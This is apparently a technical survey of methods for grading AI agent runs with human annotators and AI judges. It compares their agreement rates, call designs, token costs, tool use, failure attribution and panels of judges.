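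- 0.987 for which subgoal a step was aimed at
- 0.940 for whether the step completed it
- 0.869 for whether the step made progress
- 0.847 for whether the subgoal was feasible

These are all high. The second reader made the least difference in judging a step's subgoal, and the most in judging feasibility and progress, which are more open to interpretation. For example, if an agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist, or it may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, one reader might reasonably call it progress and another might not.

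For some purposes, the second reading added too little to justify the time it took. Annotators and reviewers agreed on whether the agent had eventually completed a subgoal in 95.6% of cases, so they disagreed on about 124 of the 2,814 subgoals. If the reviewers' work took half of the 5,000 hours, they spent about 20 hours for each disagreement. A team that only wanted to know which subgoals its agent had completed could reasonably skip the second reading. It is easier to justify for a public benchmark, because other researchers will reuse the labels and any mistakes in them.

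Extra readers can help more with verdicts. The three readers in *OSReward* agreed on 75% of runs and split two to one on the rest, so a single reader picked at random would have differed from the majority on about 8% of runs. That much disagreement could be tolerable for a rough success rate, but it is too much for labels used to test whether one AI judge is a few percentage points better than another.

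Sun and colleagues could have reached the same majority verdicts with about 2,444 readings instead of 3,384, or 28% fewer, if the third reader had read only the runs on which the first two disagreed. When the first two agree, a third can't change the majority. Mazeika and colleagues used this method when they compared agents with one another. But under this method, around 94 of Sun and colleagues' runs would never have reached the senior researchers, because only the third reader would have dissented.

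Adding readers doesn't remove every mistake, either. When the senior researchers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset, they found 18 wrong verdicts, or almost 5%. Three readers had already reviewed each of those runs, and many had also been through a senior review.

People agree much less when they compare the quality of two pieces of work. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. Graders who compared two agents' freelance projects agreed 56.9% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Similar disagreement about quality may explain why METR's maintainers rejected some of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they were mostly disagreeing about the finishing touches. Extra readers help in such cases by averaging out individual taste, but there may be no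 single right answer.

High agreement can also be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed on 94.4% of their decisions to accept or reject a project. But the graders rejected almost every project, and two people who each accepted 3% at random would agree about 94% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues checked every project that graders had judged at least as good as the human freelancer's work, instead of relying on that figure. This took little time because there were so few such projects. Two of the researchers also regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrong rejections. If agents succeeded half the time, checking every success would mean reviewing half of the projects again.

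## Should an AI judge be called once per run, per step or per criterion?

Wang and colleagues needed more than 16 hours of human work to label every step of an average run. An AI judge gave the same kinds of labels in a single call, for about 82 cents per run with the most expensive model and setting they tried. Their first design had needed hundreds of calls.

The number of calls, and how much of the run the judge reads in each, can change the cost of grading fiftyfold. For a finished run, one call is usually the best place to start. Separate calls for each criterion cost more but may be more accurate. Separate calls for each step mainly make sense while the agent is still working. A judge that uses tools to find evidence can be cheaper than a single reading or many times as expensive, depending on how much it reads.

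### The cost of four ways to read a run

The example below uses a run of 100 steps with 2,000 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in all, and a rubric with 10 criteria. The step length is realistic, since runs in OSWorld-Pro came to about 2,600 tokens per step, including screenshots. The example assumes that a million tokens cost $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. It leaves out the criteria text, which is short, and the surcharge for filling the cache, which would add at most 10 cents.

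If the judge reads the whole run once, it reads 200,000 tokens for $0.40. Caching makes no difference because the judge reads nothing twice.

If an AI judge reads the whole run once for each of ten criteria, it reads 2 million tokens, which cost $4.00. With caching, the first call still costs $0.40, but the other nine cost $0.04 each, for a total of $0.76.

The judge can also read each step together with everything before it. The first call then contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the last 200,000. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, which cost $20.20. Caching reduces the total to $2.38, because each step's tokens are charged at full price only once ($0.40) and the other 9.9 million tokens at a tenth of that price ($1.98).

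For a run of *n* steps with *t* tokens each, and a rubric with *c* criteria, the input tokens are:

whole run once = n × t

once per criterion = c × n × t

step by step = t × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

The cost of judging a run step by step grows with the square of its length. A run of 200 steps would cost $80.40 to judge this way, or $8.76 with caching, while a single reading would cost $0.80. The cost of judging once per criterion grows only in proportion to the run's length, but a long rubric can make it as expensive as judging every step. At 100 steps, the two cost about the same if the rubric has 50 criteria, and PaperBench's rubrics have over 400 on average.

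There is no such formula for a judge that uses tools, because the cost depends on what it opens. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens containing the task, the criteria and a list of the steps, then makes ten requests that return two steps each. Each call includes everything from the earlier ones, so the judge reads 330,000 tokens over 11 calls. This costs $0.66, or $0.16 with caching, but covers only 20 of the 100 steps. Opening all 100 steps two at a time would take 5.6 million tokens and cost $11.22, or $1.50 with caching. Even the cached cost is nearly four times the cost of reading the run, so this kind of judge saves money only if it can tell which steps to open.

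The table adds output and waiting time, assuming that each call writes 2,000 tokens and takes 20 seconds.

| How the judge reads the run | Calls | Input cost | Input cost with caching | Output cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run once | 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.02 | 20 seconds |
| Whole run once per criterion | 10 | $4.00 | $0.76 | $0.20 | 40 seconds |
| Each step with everything before it | 100 | $20.20 | $2.38 | $2.00 | 33 minutes |
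| Ten look-ups with tools | 11 | $0.66 | $0.16 | $0.22 | 4 minutes |

A single call grading all ten criteria would write more than 2,000 tokens. If it wrote 2,000 for each criterion, its output would also cost $0.20, and the call would take longer.

The waiting times depend on which calls can run at the same time. Once the first criterion's call has filled the cache, the other nine can run together. The per-step calls could also run together if the agent has already finished, but most would miss the cache unless an earlier call had put the whole run there.

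### Getting the cached price

Caching only works if a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, as *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains. The trajectory therefore has to come first and the criterion last. If each prompt opened with its criterion, no two prompts would begin the same way, and the ten readings would cost $4.00 instead of $0.76. Putting the current time at the top of each prompt would have the same effect.

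Actual savings may be smaller than in the example, where caching cuts the input cost by 81% with one call per criterion and by 88% with one call per step. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% in total cost over 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models were doing tasks, and caching should be easier for a judge that keeps rereading one finished run. Some discounts are also larger than the one assumed here. GPT-6.2 Sol's cached price is a twentieth of its normal input price, which would reduce the step-by-step cost from $2.38 to $1.39.

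### One call per criterion

With caching, the ten separate readings cost $0.36 more than a single one. The main reason to pay for them is accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on how well answers follow instructions, found that judges were more reliable when they graded one criterion at a time, probably because a judge with a long checklist sometimes overlooks an item. Separate calls may also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the grades on others.

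Calling the judge separately for each criterion may improve accuracy only slightly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive models on about a thousand short texts, such as student essays and chatbot replies, with around five criteria each. Each model graded the texts once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Accuracy differed little between the two methods. Separate grading took about five times as many calls, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it cost only 1.82 times as much, or 2.36 times without caching.

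The ratio was so low partly because the texts were short and cost little to reread. An agent's run is much longer, and the ratio in the example is 10 without caching. Caching lowers it to 1.9, which is close to what Rao and Callison-Burch measured.

Neither study used long agent runs, where a judge has far more material to search for each criterion. Separate calls could help more on such runs, or they could repeat the same mistakes. A team with gold labels can find out by grading 50 labelled runs both ways. This would cost about $78 at the example's prices, including output, which is little compared with the cost of the labels.

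### How OSWorld-Pro's judge went from hundreds of calls to one

The judge in OSWorld-Pro gives each step the same four labels as the human annotators: subgoal, feasibility, progress and completion. Wang and colleagues first used a separate call for every combination of step and subgoal. Each call contained one screenshot with the agent's reasoning and action, and the judge decided whether the step was aimed at that subgoal. If it was, further calls covered the other three labels.

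An average run had 55 steps and nine subgoals, so it needed about 500 calls, not counting follow-up questions. The calls were independent, so they could all run at once. Each call was short because it contained only one step, but the judge read every step about nine times.

This design also prevented the judge from using earlier steps to work out which subgoal a step was aimed at. The agent has to complete the subgoals in order, so a step is nearly always aimed at the same subgoal as the previous step or at the next subgoal. Without the earlier steps, a screenshot of a half-finished spreadsheet could fit several subgoals.

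The team's next design used one call per step. The judge saw all the subgoals at once, together with a list of the ones it had assigned to earlier steps. This cut the number of calls to about 55, but each call had to wait for the previous answer, so a run would take 18 minutes at 20 seconds per call. A wrong answer could also mislead the judge on later steps. *Agent-as-a-Judge* reported this problem in 2024, when its judge did worse with a memory of its earlier judgments because one error could lead to others.

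Wang and colleagues then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from previous calls, so they put the whole run into one call. The judge now gets every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in order, and returns the labels for all steps together. This avoids waiting for a chain of calls and lets the judge use later steps when labeling earlier ones. That should help with feasibility, since a menu option that seems to be missing at step 20 may turn up at step 30.

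This design sends hundreds of screenshots in one request, which can come to 500 MB. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors because the request was too big, had too many images or exceeded the context window. A team that wanted to use one of those models, perhaps to avoid having a model grade itself, would have to change the design.

Smaller images are one way around these limits. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave judges up to 300 screenshots in one call by shrinking each to 512 × 332 pixels. For models that still could not take that much input, they combined four screenshots into one image. However, small text can become hard to read.

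The best version of OSWorld-Pro's single-call judge matched the human labels for subgoal completion in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for two people. It was much worse at judging feasibility and progress. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the two earlier designs, so it isn't clear whether moving to one call made the labels more accurate or only cheaper and faster.

### When the judge can't see what comes next

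A judge that reads a finished run benefits from hindsight, but some uses rule that out. A judge that has to stop an agent before it emails the wrong customers must decide before the run ends. Hindsight can also be a problem in training, where a process reward model scores each step of an agent's work so that training can reward good steps as well as good results. Developers who want such a model to score steps as they happen need examples of judgments made without seeing later steps.

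In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from agent runs in customer service and data analysis. An AI judge assessed each of the agent's model calls separately. The judge was given the agent's input and output for that call, but nothing that came later and none of its own earlier judgments. It had to explain any error it found.

Three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, then checked the flagged errors with access to the whole run. The step flagged by the best judge contained an error in about 88% of cases, and the judge's explanation was also right in about 65%. The judges were open models from 2025, so current models may well do better.

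Some of the false alarms were probably unavoidable, because a judge working live can't see whether the agent is about to fix something. In one coding run, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step, and a person who could see the following steps rejected the criticism.

The 88% also doesn't measure missed errors, because people reviewed only the steps a judge had flagged. A judge that caught one obvious error per run and missed five others could score very well. Pisupati and colleagues chose this method to save time. Checking the flags took 20 to 30 minutes per run, while they cite about two hours for annotating a coding run from scratch.

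A live judge of this kind is expensive because, like the agent, it receives the whole history again at every step. If both use the same model, the judge could roughly double the token cost of the run. Caching is also less dependable. If the cache lasts five minutes and the agent spends 20 minutes running a script, the judge's next call is billed at full price for the whole history. Halfway through the example, that call would cost $0.20 instead of about $0.02.

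Checking every tenth step would cut the input cost in the example from $20.20 to $2.20, or from $2.38 to $0.58 with caching. But the warning could come up to nine steps late, which is no use if the agent has already sent the email. It might be better to call the judge only before actions that are hard to undo.

A team that only wants to grade a finished run has little reason to hide the later steps from the judge, because it would pay more and give the judge less evidence.

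### Finding the step where a run went wrong

To fix an agent, developers may need to know which step caused a failure, but they may not need a label for every step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a judge to find that step. The failure logs came from 127 multi-agent systems, and people had marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

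In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step responsible for the decisive error. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log from the beginning, decides after each step whether the error has happened, and stops once it decides that it has. In binary search, it reads the log, decides which half contains the error, and repeats this with that half until one step is left.

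All-at-once reading used 17,106 tokens on average, binary search 34,659 and step-by-step reading 87,720. Binary search uses about twice as many tokens as all-at-once reading because each round covers half as much text as the one before, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. In the 100-step example, binary search would take about seven calls and cost roughly $0.80. Step-by-step reading used only about five times as many tokens as all-at-once reading because it can stop early.

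The extra tokens improved accuracy little. All-at-once reading was best at naming the responsible agent, at 53.5% accuracy. Step-by-step reading was best at naming the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with under 10% for all-at-once reading. Binary search ranked between the two on both measures. All three methods did worse on longer logs.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The judge first read the whole run and named an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This was better at finding the step but took 149,177 tokens, more than the two methods separately, probably because the judge skipped other agents' errors and so read further before stopping.

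More recent methods do better by organising the search. In Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, the judge begins by working out how the task should be solved, without looking at the agent's steps. It then:

1. summarises the run in short sections and looks for places that differ from what it expected
2. traces which of the suspicious steps introduced an error and which merely built on an earlier one
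3. examines up to three remaining candidates and considers whether correcting each would have led to the right result

This method did better than an earlier specialised one but still failed to find the right step in more than half of the logs. It found the right step in 46.0% of the shorter, automatically generated logs and 29.1% of the longer ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for the earlier method.

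Using a stronger model in the same simple way does not seem to solve the problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested several models on the same logs and found that larger ones weren't consistently better. On the longer logs, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

Part of the difficulty may come from the gold labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that the decisive step is often ambiguous, even to people. If an agent misreads a file at step 12 and misses a chance to notice the mistake at step 30, a reviewer could reasonably blame either step.

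A single reading of the run seems a sensible default for finding failures too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one because it balances cost and accuracy well. A developer should treat the judge's answer as a suggestion of where to start reading.

### Judges that look for their own evidence

A person grading a long run usually looks at the result, opens the files that seem relevant and goes back to the log if something is odd, rather than giving every step the same attention. An AI judge with tools can work in a similar way.

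*Agent-as-a-Judge* was an early test of this idea, in 2024. Its judge graded 165 runs, three agents' attempts at each of 55 small software tasks, in about two hours of computing and for about 19 cents per run. Three human graders had spent 86.5 hours on the same work, including 28.5 hours discussing disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The judge with tools was also more accurate than the one without. When neither could read the agents' trajectories, the judge with tools agreed with the human consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements, depending on the agent, compared with 60% to 84% for the judge without tools.

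The researchers added the judge's abilities one at a time. For one agent's work, agreement was 65% when the judge could only answer questions about the requirements. It rose to 76% with a map of how the project's files connected, to 82% when the judge could read files, and to 90% when it could locate the files relevant to each requirement. Most of the gain came from helping the judge find the right material. But these projects had only a few hundred lines of code, and a modern agent's run can be far harder to search.

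Later results are more mixed. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that decide whether the agent or a faulty task caused a failed run. It tested each of three models with only the text, with file-reading tools, and with a full computing environment where it could run code. GPT-5.2 Codex with the full environment came close to human agreement (kappa 0.83), but the environment's benefit varied by model. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and produced plausible excuses for the agent.

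Lù and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison on long runs. They had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions on a computer, with a median of 121 steps per recording. A recording counts as a success when matched with its own instruction, and swapping the two instructions turns it into a failure that looks very much like a success. In one such failure, someone designs and exports a logo properly, but the logo contains a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction called for.

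Eight models judged these recordings both in a single reading and with tools. The scores below are for the harder part of the benchmark. They show balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Single reading | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
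| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Tools do not by themselves make a judge more accurate. Four models did better with tools and four did worse. GPT-5.5 improved by 12 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost 13 and did slightly worse than guessing. You et al. likewise found uneven gains when they compared five judges of this kind on three other benchmarks.

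The comparison isn't perfectly fair. In the single reading, models got shrunken screenshots, so some of GPT-5.5's improvement with tools may come from seeing sharper images. The researchers also selected the harder recordings by testing three open models with tools, one of them an older Qwen, which could put the newer Qwen models at a disadvantage when they use tools. On the easier recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B still did better without tools, but only slightly (96.0% versus 93.6%), and GPT-5.5 again did better with them (92.6% versus 84.4%).

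Token counts were high even though the judges looked at less of the run. GPT-5.5 made about 19 tool calls per recording and opened only 12 screenshots, but it processed 514,000 input tokens, for $0.40. Gemini 3.1 Pro processed nearly 1.4 million, for $0.62, and was only 0.3 points more accurate than in a single reading. As in the worked example, resending the history with every call can cancel out the savings from looking at less of the run.

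The type of error matters as well as the average. In a single reading, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 94% of the successful recordings but rejected only 62% of the failures. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 72% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures. A developer choosing runs as training examples might prefer GPT-5.5 because it accepts fewer failed runs, even though it rejects more successful ones.

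The software that connects a model to its tools can affect its score more than whether it has tools. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with OpenAI's Codex and 70.4% with OpenCode, but 51.2% with OpenHands. A team that tested only OpenHands could conclude that the model was useless as a judge, even though it would have scored 77.6% with a single call.

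## Do more expensive AI judges grade more accurately?

More expensive AI judges usually grade more accurately, but mostly on difficult cases, and each extra dollar tends to buy less accuracy than the one before. In PaperBench, for example, spending an extra $764 per attempt raised the judge's F1 by only 0.01.

OSReward and OSWorld-Pro provide the best measurements on long runs, but their results seem to conflict at first. In OSReward, a judge that costs 1/42 as much as the most accurate one is nearly as accurate. In OSWorld-Pro, the cheapest model is clearly less accurate than the others.

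### Easy runs hide the difference

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on the 1,019 runs in OSReward. Each judge got the agent's written reasoning and actions for the whole run, but only the last five screenshots, and gave one verdict per run. The table shows seven of the judges, with list or market prices from May 2026. The hard runs are a subset of 284, mostly runs on which the human readers had disagreed.

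| Judge | Cost for 1,019 runs | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $20.37 | 85.9% | 54.8% | 83.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | $7.96 | 85.8% | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $6.20 | 85.2% | 58.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
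| GPT-5 mini | $2.17 | 86.1% | 56.3% | 79.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cost 8 to 10 cents per run graded, a range that reflects the two totals Sun and colleagues give, $86.04 and about $100. Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth of a cent per run and was only 2.7 points less accurate on the full set, but 12.7 points less accurate on the hard runs.

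The overall gap is small because Opus 4.8, the more expensive judge, had no advantage on the remaining 735 runs. The percentages imply that Gemini 3 Flash graded about 98.6% of them correctly and Opus about 97.4%. Opus's whole lead came from the hard runs, where it graded about 36 more correctly. A team with mostly easy runs would be wasting its money on Opus. The more hard runs a team has, the less it can rely on the average from a mixed set like this one.

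Part of the gap on the hard runs comes from how strict the judges are, rather than how skilled. About 70% of these runs are failures, so a program that marked every run a failure without reading it would score as well as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3 Flash marks most runs as successes, which lowers its score a lot here. If successes and failures count equally, the gap shrinks to 4.5 points, with Opus at 69.7% and Gemini at 65.2%. By that measure, Qwen3.5 397B did slightly better than GPT-5.5 (67.9% against 67.0%) for less than a fifth of the price.

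Opus 4.8 is stricter on the full set too. It costs $84 more than Gemini 3 Flash and catches about 53 more of the 579 failed runs, but it also rejects about 24 more of the 440 successful ones.

Lù and colleagues found a similar pattern on recorded computer tasks. Their scores count successes and failures equally, so strictness doesn't explain it. On the easier recordings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.6% and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.7%. On the harder ones, Opus scored 76.0% and Haiku scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

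Price is a less reliable guide to accuracy when comparing judges from different companies. Kimi K2.5 cost ten times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and did worse on both the full set and the hard runs.

### Why judges accept failed runs

Most of the judges in OSReward were too lenient. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one, and even for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task.

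Judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that wrongly concludes it has finished will usually write that it has, so the record resembles that of a successful run. In one such run, the agent never ran the specific terminal command the task required. In another, it entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were clearly nonzero.

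A judge will reject a run like this only if it notices one specific fault among dozens of steps that look fine.

Using a more expensive model doesn't help if the judge isn't shown the evidence it needs. On runs from OSWorld, an older benchmark of computer tasks, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs were longer than 16 steps, and they accepted 37% of failed runs, up from 20%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that the agent completed a long task.

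Changing what the judge reads can therefore matter more than changing the model. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated customer-support runs. Some of these faults didn't change the agent's final reply. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with such faults, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the faultless versions just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 faultless runs. A scripted support desk is much simpler than most real work, so these results are probably close to the best case.

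Judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested language-model judges on 292 web-agent runs. Between 77% and 89% of the runs the judges accepted were real successes, but they accepted only 35% to 65% of all successful runs. The judges received no screenshots and only a shortened text version of the final page, so they may often have been unable to confirm that the agent had succeeded.

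### The price of a point of accuracy

The comparison in OSWorld-Pro is more controlled. Wang and colleagues ran three sizes of one model, GPT-5.6 (Luna is the smallest and Sol the largest), each at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting affects how much the model reasons before it answers.

The table gives each judge's step-level accuracy, measured as the average F1 over the four labels for each step, and the cost of judging all 305 runs. The costs use OpenAI's list prices at the time of the study (September 2026), without caching.

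| Reasoning effort | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 ($9.53) | 77.2 ($95.36) | 74.8 ($188.99) |
| Low | 70.6 ($9.66) | 75.6 ($97.74) | 78.4 ($192.88) |
| Medium | 71.3 ($9.90) | 76.2 ($98.89) | 80.1 ($198.52) |
| High | 72.9 ($11.28) | 77.1 ($103.44) | 81.5 ($206.26) |
| Extra high | 74.5 ($13.11) | 79.3 ($114.51) | 82.0 ($219.51) |
| Maximum | 75.7 ($15.45) | 80.9 ($155.04) | 82.0 ($249.60) |

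At maximum effort, Terra costs $139.59 more than Luna and scores 5.2 points higher, or about $27 per extra point. Sol costs $94.56 more than Terra and scores only 1.1 points higher, or about $86 per extra point. The $86 figure is very rough because repeat runs of the same judge differed by up to 0.6 points. Sol scored 82.0 at both extra high and maximum effort, though maximum effort cost about $30 more.

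More reasoning is often better value than a larger model. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for less than a sixth of the price.

Extra reasoning is cheap here because most of the money goes on reading. Every judge read about 145,000 tokens per run at every level of reasoning effort. The totals imply that Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so reading the 305 runs cost $176 even with no reasoning. Raising Sol's effort from none to medium added less than $10 and gained 5.3 points, or under $2 per point. Going from medium to maximum cost about $27 per point.

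The average also hides large differences between the labels. At maximum effort, these were the F1 scores:

| Label | Luna | Terra | Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step was aimed at | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 58.9 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 52.8 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

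Nearly all of the larger models' advantage was in judging progress. Luna was at least as good as the others at identifying the subgoal, and only slightly worse at recognising completion. A team that only wants to know which subgoals its agent had finished by the end of a run could use Luna at maximum effort, which got 91.2% of them right for 5 cents per run. Sol got 94.1% right for 82 cents.

More reasoning effort sometimes made the labels worse. Sol's F1 for feasibility fell from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort. People marked 15.3% of the labels as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. A model that reasons longer may find more ways a subgoal could still be possible. Luna and Terra also did slightly worse overall at low effort than with no reasoning. It is therefore safer for a team to test a few settings on its own gold labels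 than to assume the highest is best.

Sun and colleagues found that extra thinking helped weaker models more. It added 2.8 points for the weakest model they tested this way, but only 0.4 for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6.

OSReward and OSWorld-Pro give different impressions of how much a more expensive judge helps, mainly because their averages include different things. OSReward's average consists largely of runs that even a cheap judge grades correctly. In OSWorld-Pro, judging progress counts for a quarter of the score, and small models are bad at it. In both, a more expensive judge does noticeably better on only some decisions.

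These prices are already going out of date. If GPT-6.2 Sol used as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol did at maximum effort, judging the 305 runs would cost about $125 at its December 2026 price, half as much as before. Shorter records are far cheaper to judge. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports actual bills from October 2026 of 1.1 to 2.7 cents per task for using Claude Sonnet 5 to find the first wrong step.

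### Asking the same judge again

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same input. When Sun and colleagues reran judges with some randomness switched on, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of a GPT-5.5 judge disagreed with each other on 3.3% of 941 decisions, about as often as each disagreed with people (3.6% and 3.4%).

Averaging several scores reduces this kind of error. Suppose a judge's score for a run is the correct score plus a fixed error *b*, which is the same every time, and a random error with variance σ². Averaging *n* scores gives:

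expected squared error = b² + σ² ÷ n

Calling the judge more times reduces random error but not systematic error. If the judge always overlooks the same missing file, it will still miss that file after a hundred calls.

Voting can even make pass-or-fail verdicts less accurate. If a judge wrongly accepts a particular failed run 30% of the time, a majority vote over three calls accepts it 21.6% of the time. But if the judge wrongly accepts it 80% of the time, the vote accepts it 89.6% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors on runs the judge usually grades correctly but increases them on convincing failures, which a team would most like to catch.

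Caching makes repeat calls cheap. In the earlier example of a 200,000-token run, the first call costs $0.42, including output, and each repeat costs $0.06, so three verdicts cost $0.54, or 29% more than one.

Newer models may have less random error to remove. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges look for the step where each run went wrong, three times per run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer all three times on most runs, while the older GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on only a minority. But consistent judges can still be wrong. The study's four main judges all chose the same step in only 8 of 70 runs, so at least one judge was wrong on each of the other 62, unless more than one answer was acceptable.

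### Panels of different judges

Using different models should help more, because they might not share the same fixed errors. In practice, they share many of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation ρ between its members' errors:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the judges' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and three judges count as three independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three counted as 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Even a hundred judges with that correlation would count as fewer than 1.8.

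The models chose the better of two answers, a much shorter task than judging an agent's run. On one set of questions, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while the individual models averaged 92%. On another set, about safety, the vote was right 68.0% of the time and the individual models averaged 71%.

Adding weaker models doesn't reliably help either. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones. On the first set, this panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but it was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the panel of three. It did better than the panel of three on the safety questions, where it was right 71.3% of the time.

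Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven families, which had to decide how two sentences were logically related. On the first set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On a second set, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single one by only 0.06 points, and it needed three times as many calls.

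A team needs gold labels to identify the best single judge. Without them, a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

The evidence from long agent runs is similar. In OSReward, a vote among the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, but cost several times as much. In 99% of the runs, at least one of the judges was right, but voting doesn't identify which one. The extra money might be better spent having a person read the runs where the judges disagree.

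### Sending repeat calls where scores vary most

For teams that repeat their judge calls, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes giving more calls to the items whose scores vary most. If an item's scores have variance σ² and the judge has scored it *n* times, the average score has variance σ² ÷ *n*. The paper's basic method, *ROBIN*, gives each new call to the item with the largest σ² ÷ *n*, so an item's share of the calls ends up proportional to σ².

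For example, suppose a team has 500 calls to grade 100 items. Repeated scores of the same item have a variance of 0.1 for 90 of the items and 1.6 for the ten difficult ones. With five calls per item, the average scores of the difficult items have a typical error of 0.57. ROBIN instead allocates 32 calls to each difficult item and two to each of the others, so the typical error is 0.22 for all 100 items. Reaching that error on the difficult items with the same number of calls for every item would take 3,200 calls.

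A team doesn't normally know the variances in advance. *ROBIN-HOOD*, the practical version, works in two stages:

1. It scores every item the same number of times and estimates each item's variance.
2. It then follows ROBIN's rule, but with a deliberately high estimate of the variance, so that it doesn't neglect an item whose first few scores happened to agree.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 chatbot answers. Two small models rated each answer for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers collected 30 ratings per answer for each quality and simulated further calls by drawing from those ratings. They defined error as the distance from the judge's own long-run average, and measured the largest error on any answer. For helpfulness rated by GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error was 0.265 after 50,000 calls with ROBIN-HOOD, compared with 0.291 after 100,000 calls spread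 equally across the answers.

The paper concludes that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls as equal treatment. That seems a little optimistic, since ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls matched or beat equal treatment with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations of model and quality. With the same number of calls, ROBIN-HOOD was always better.

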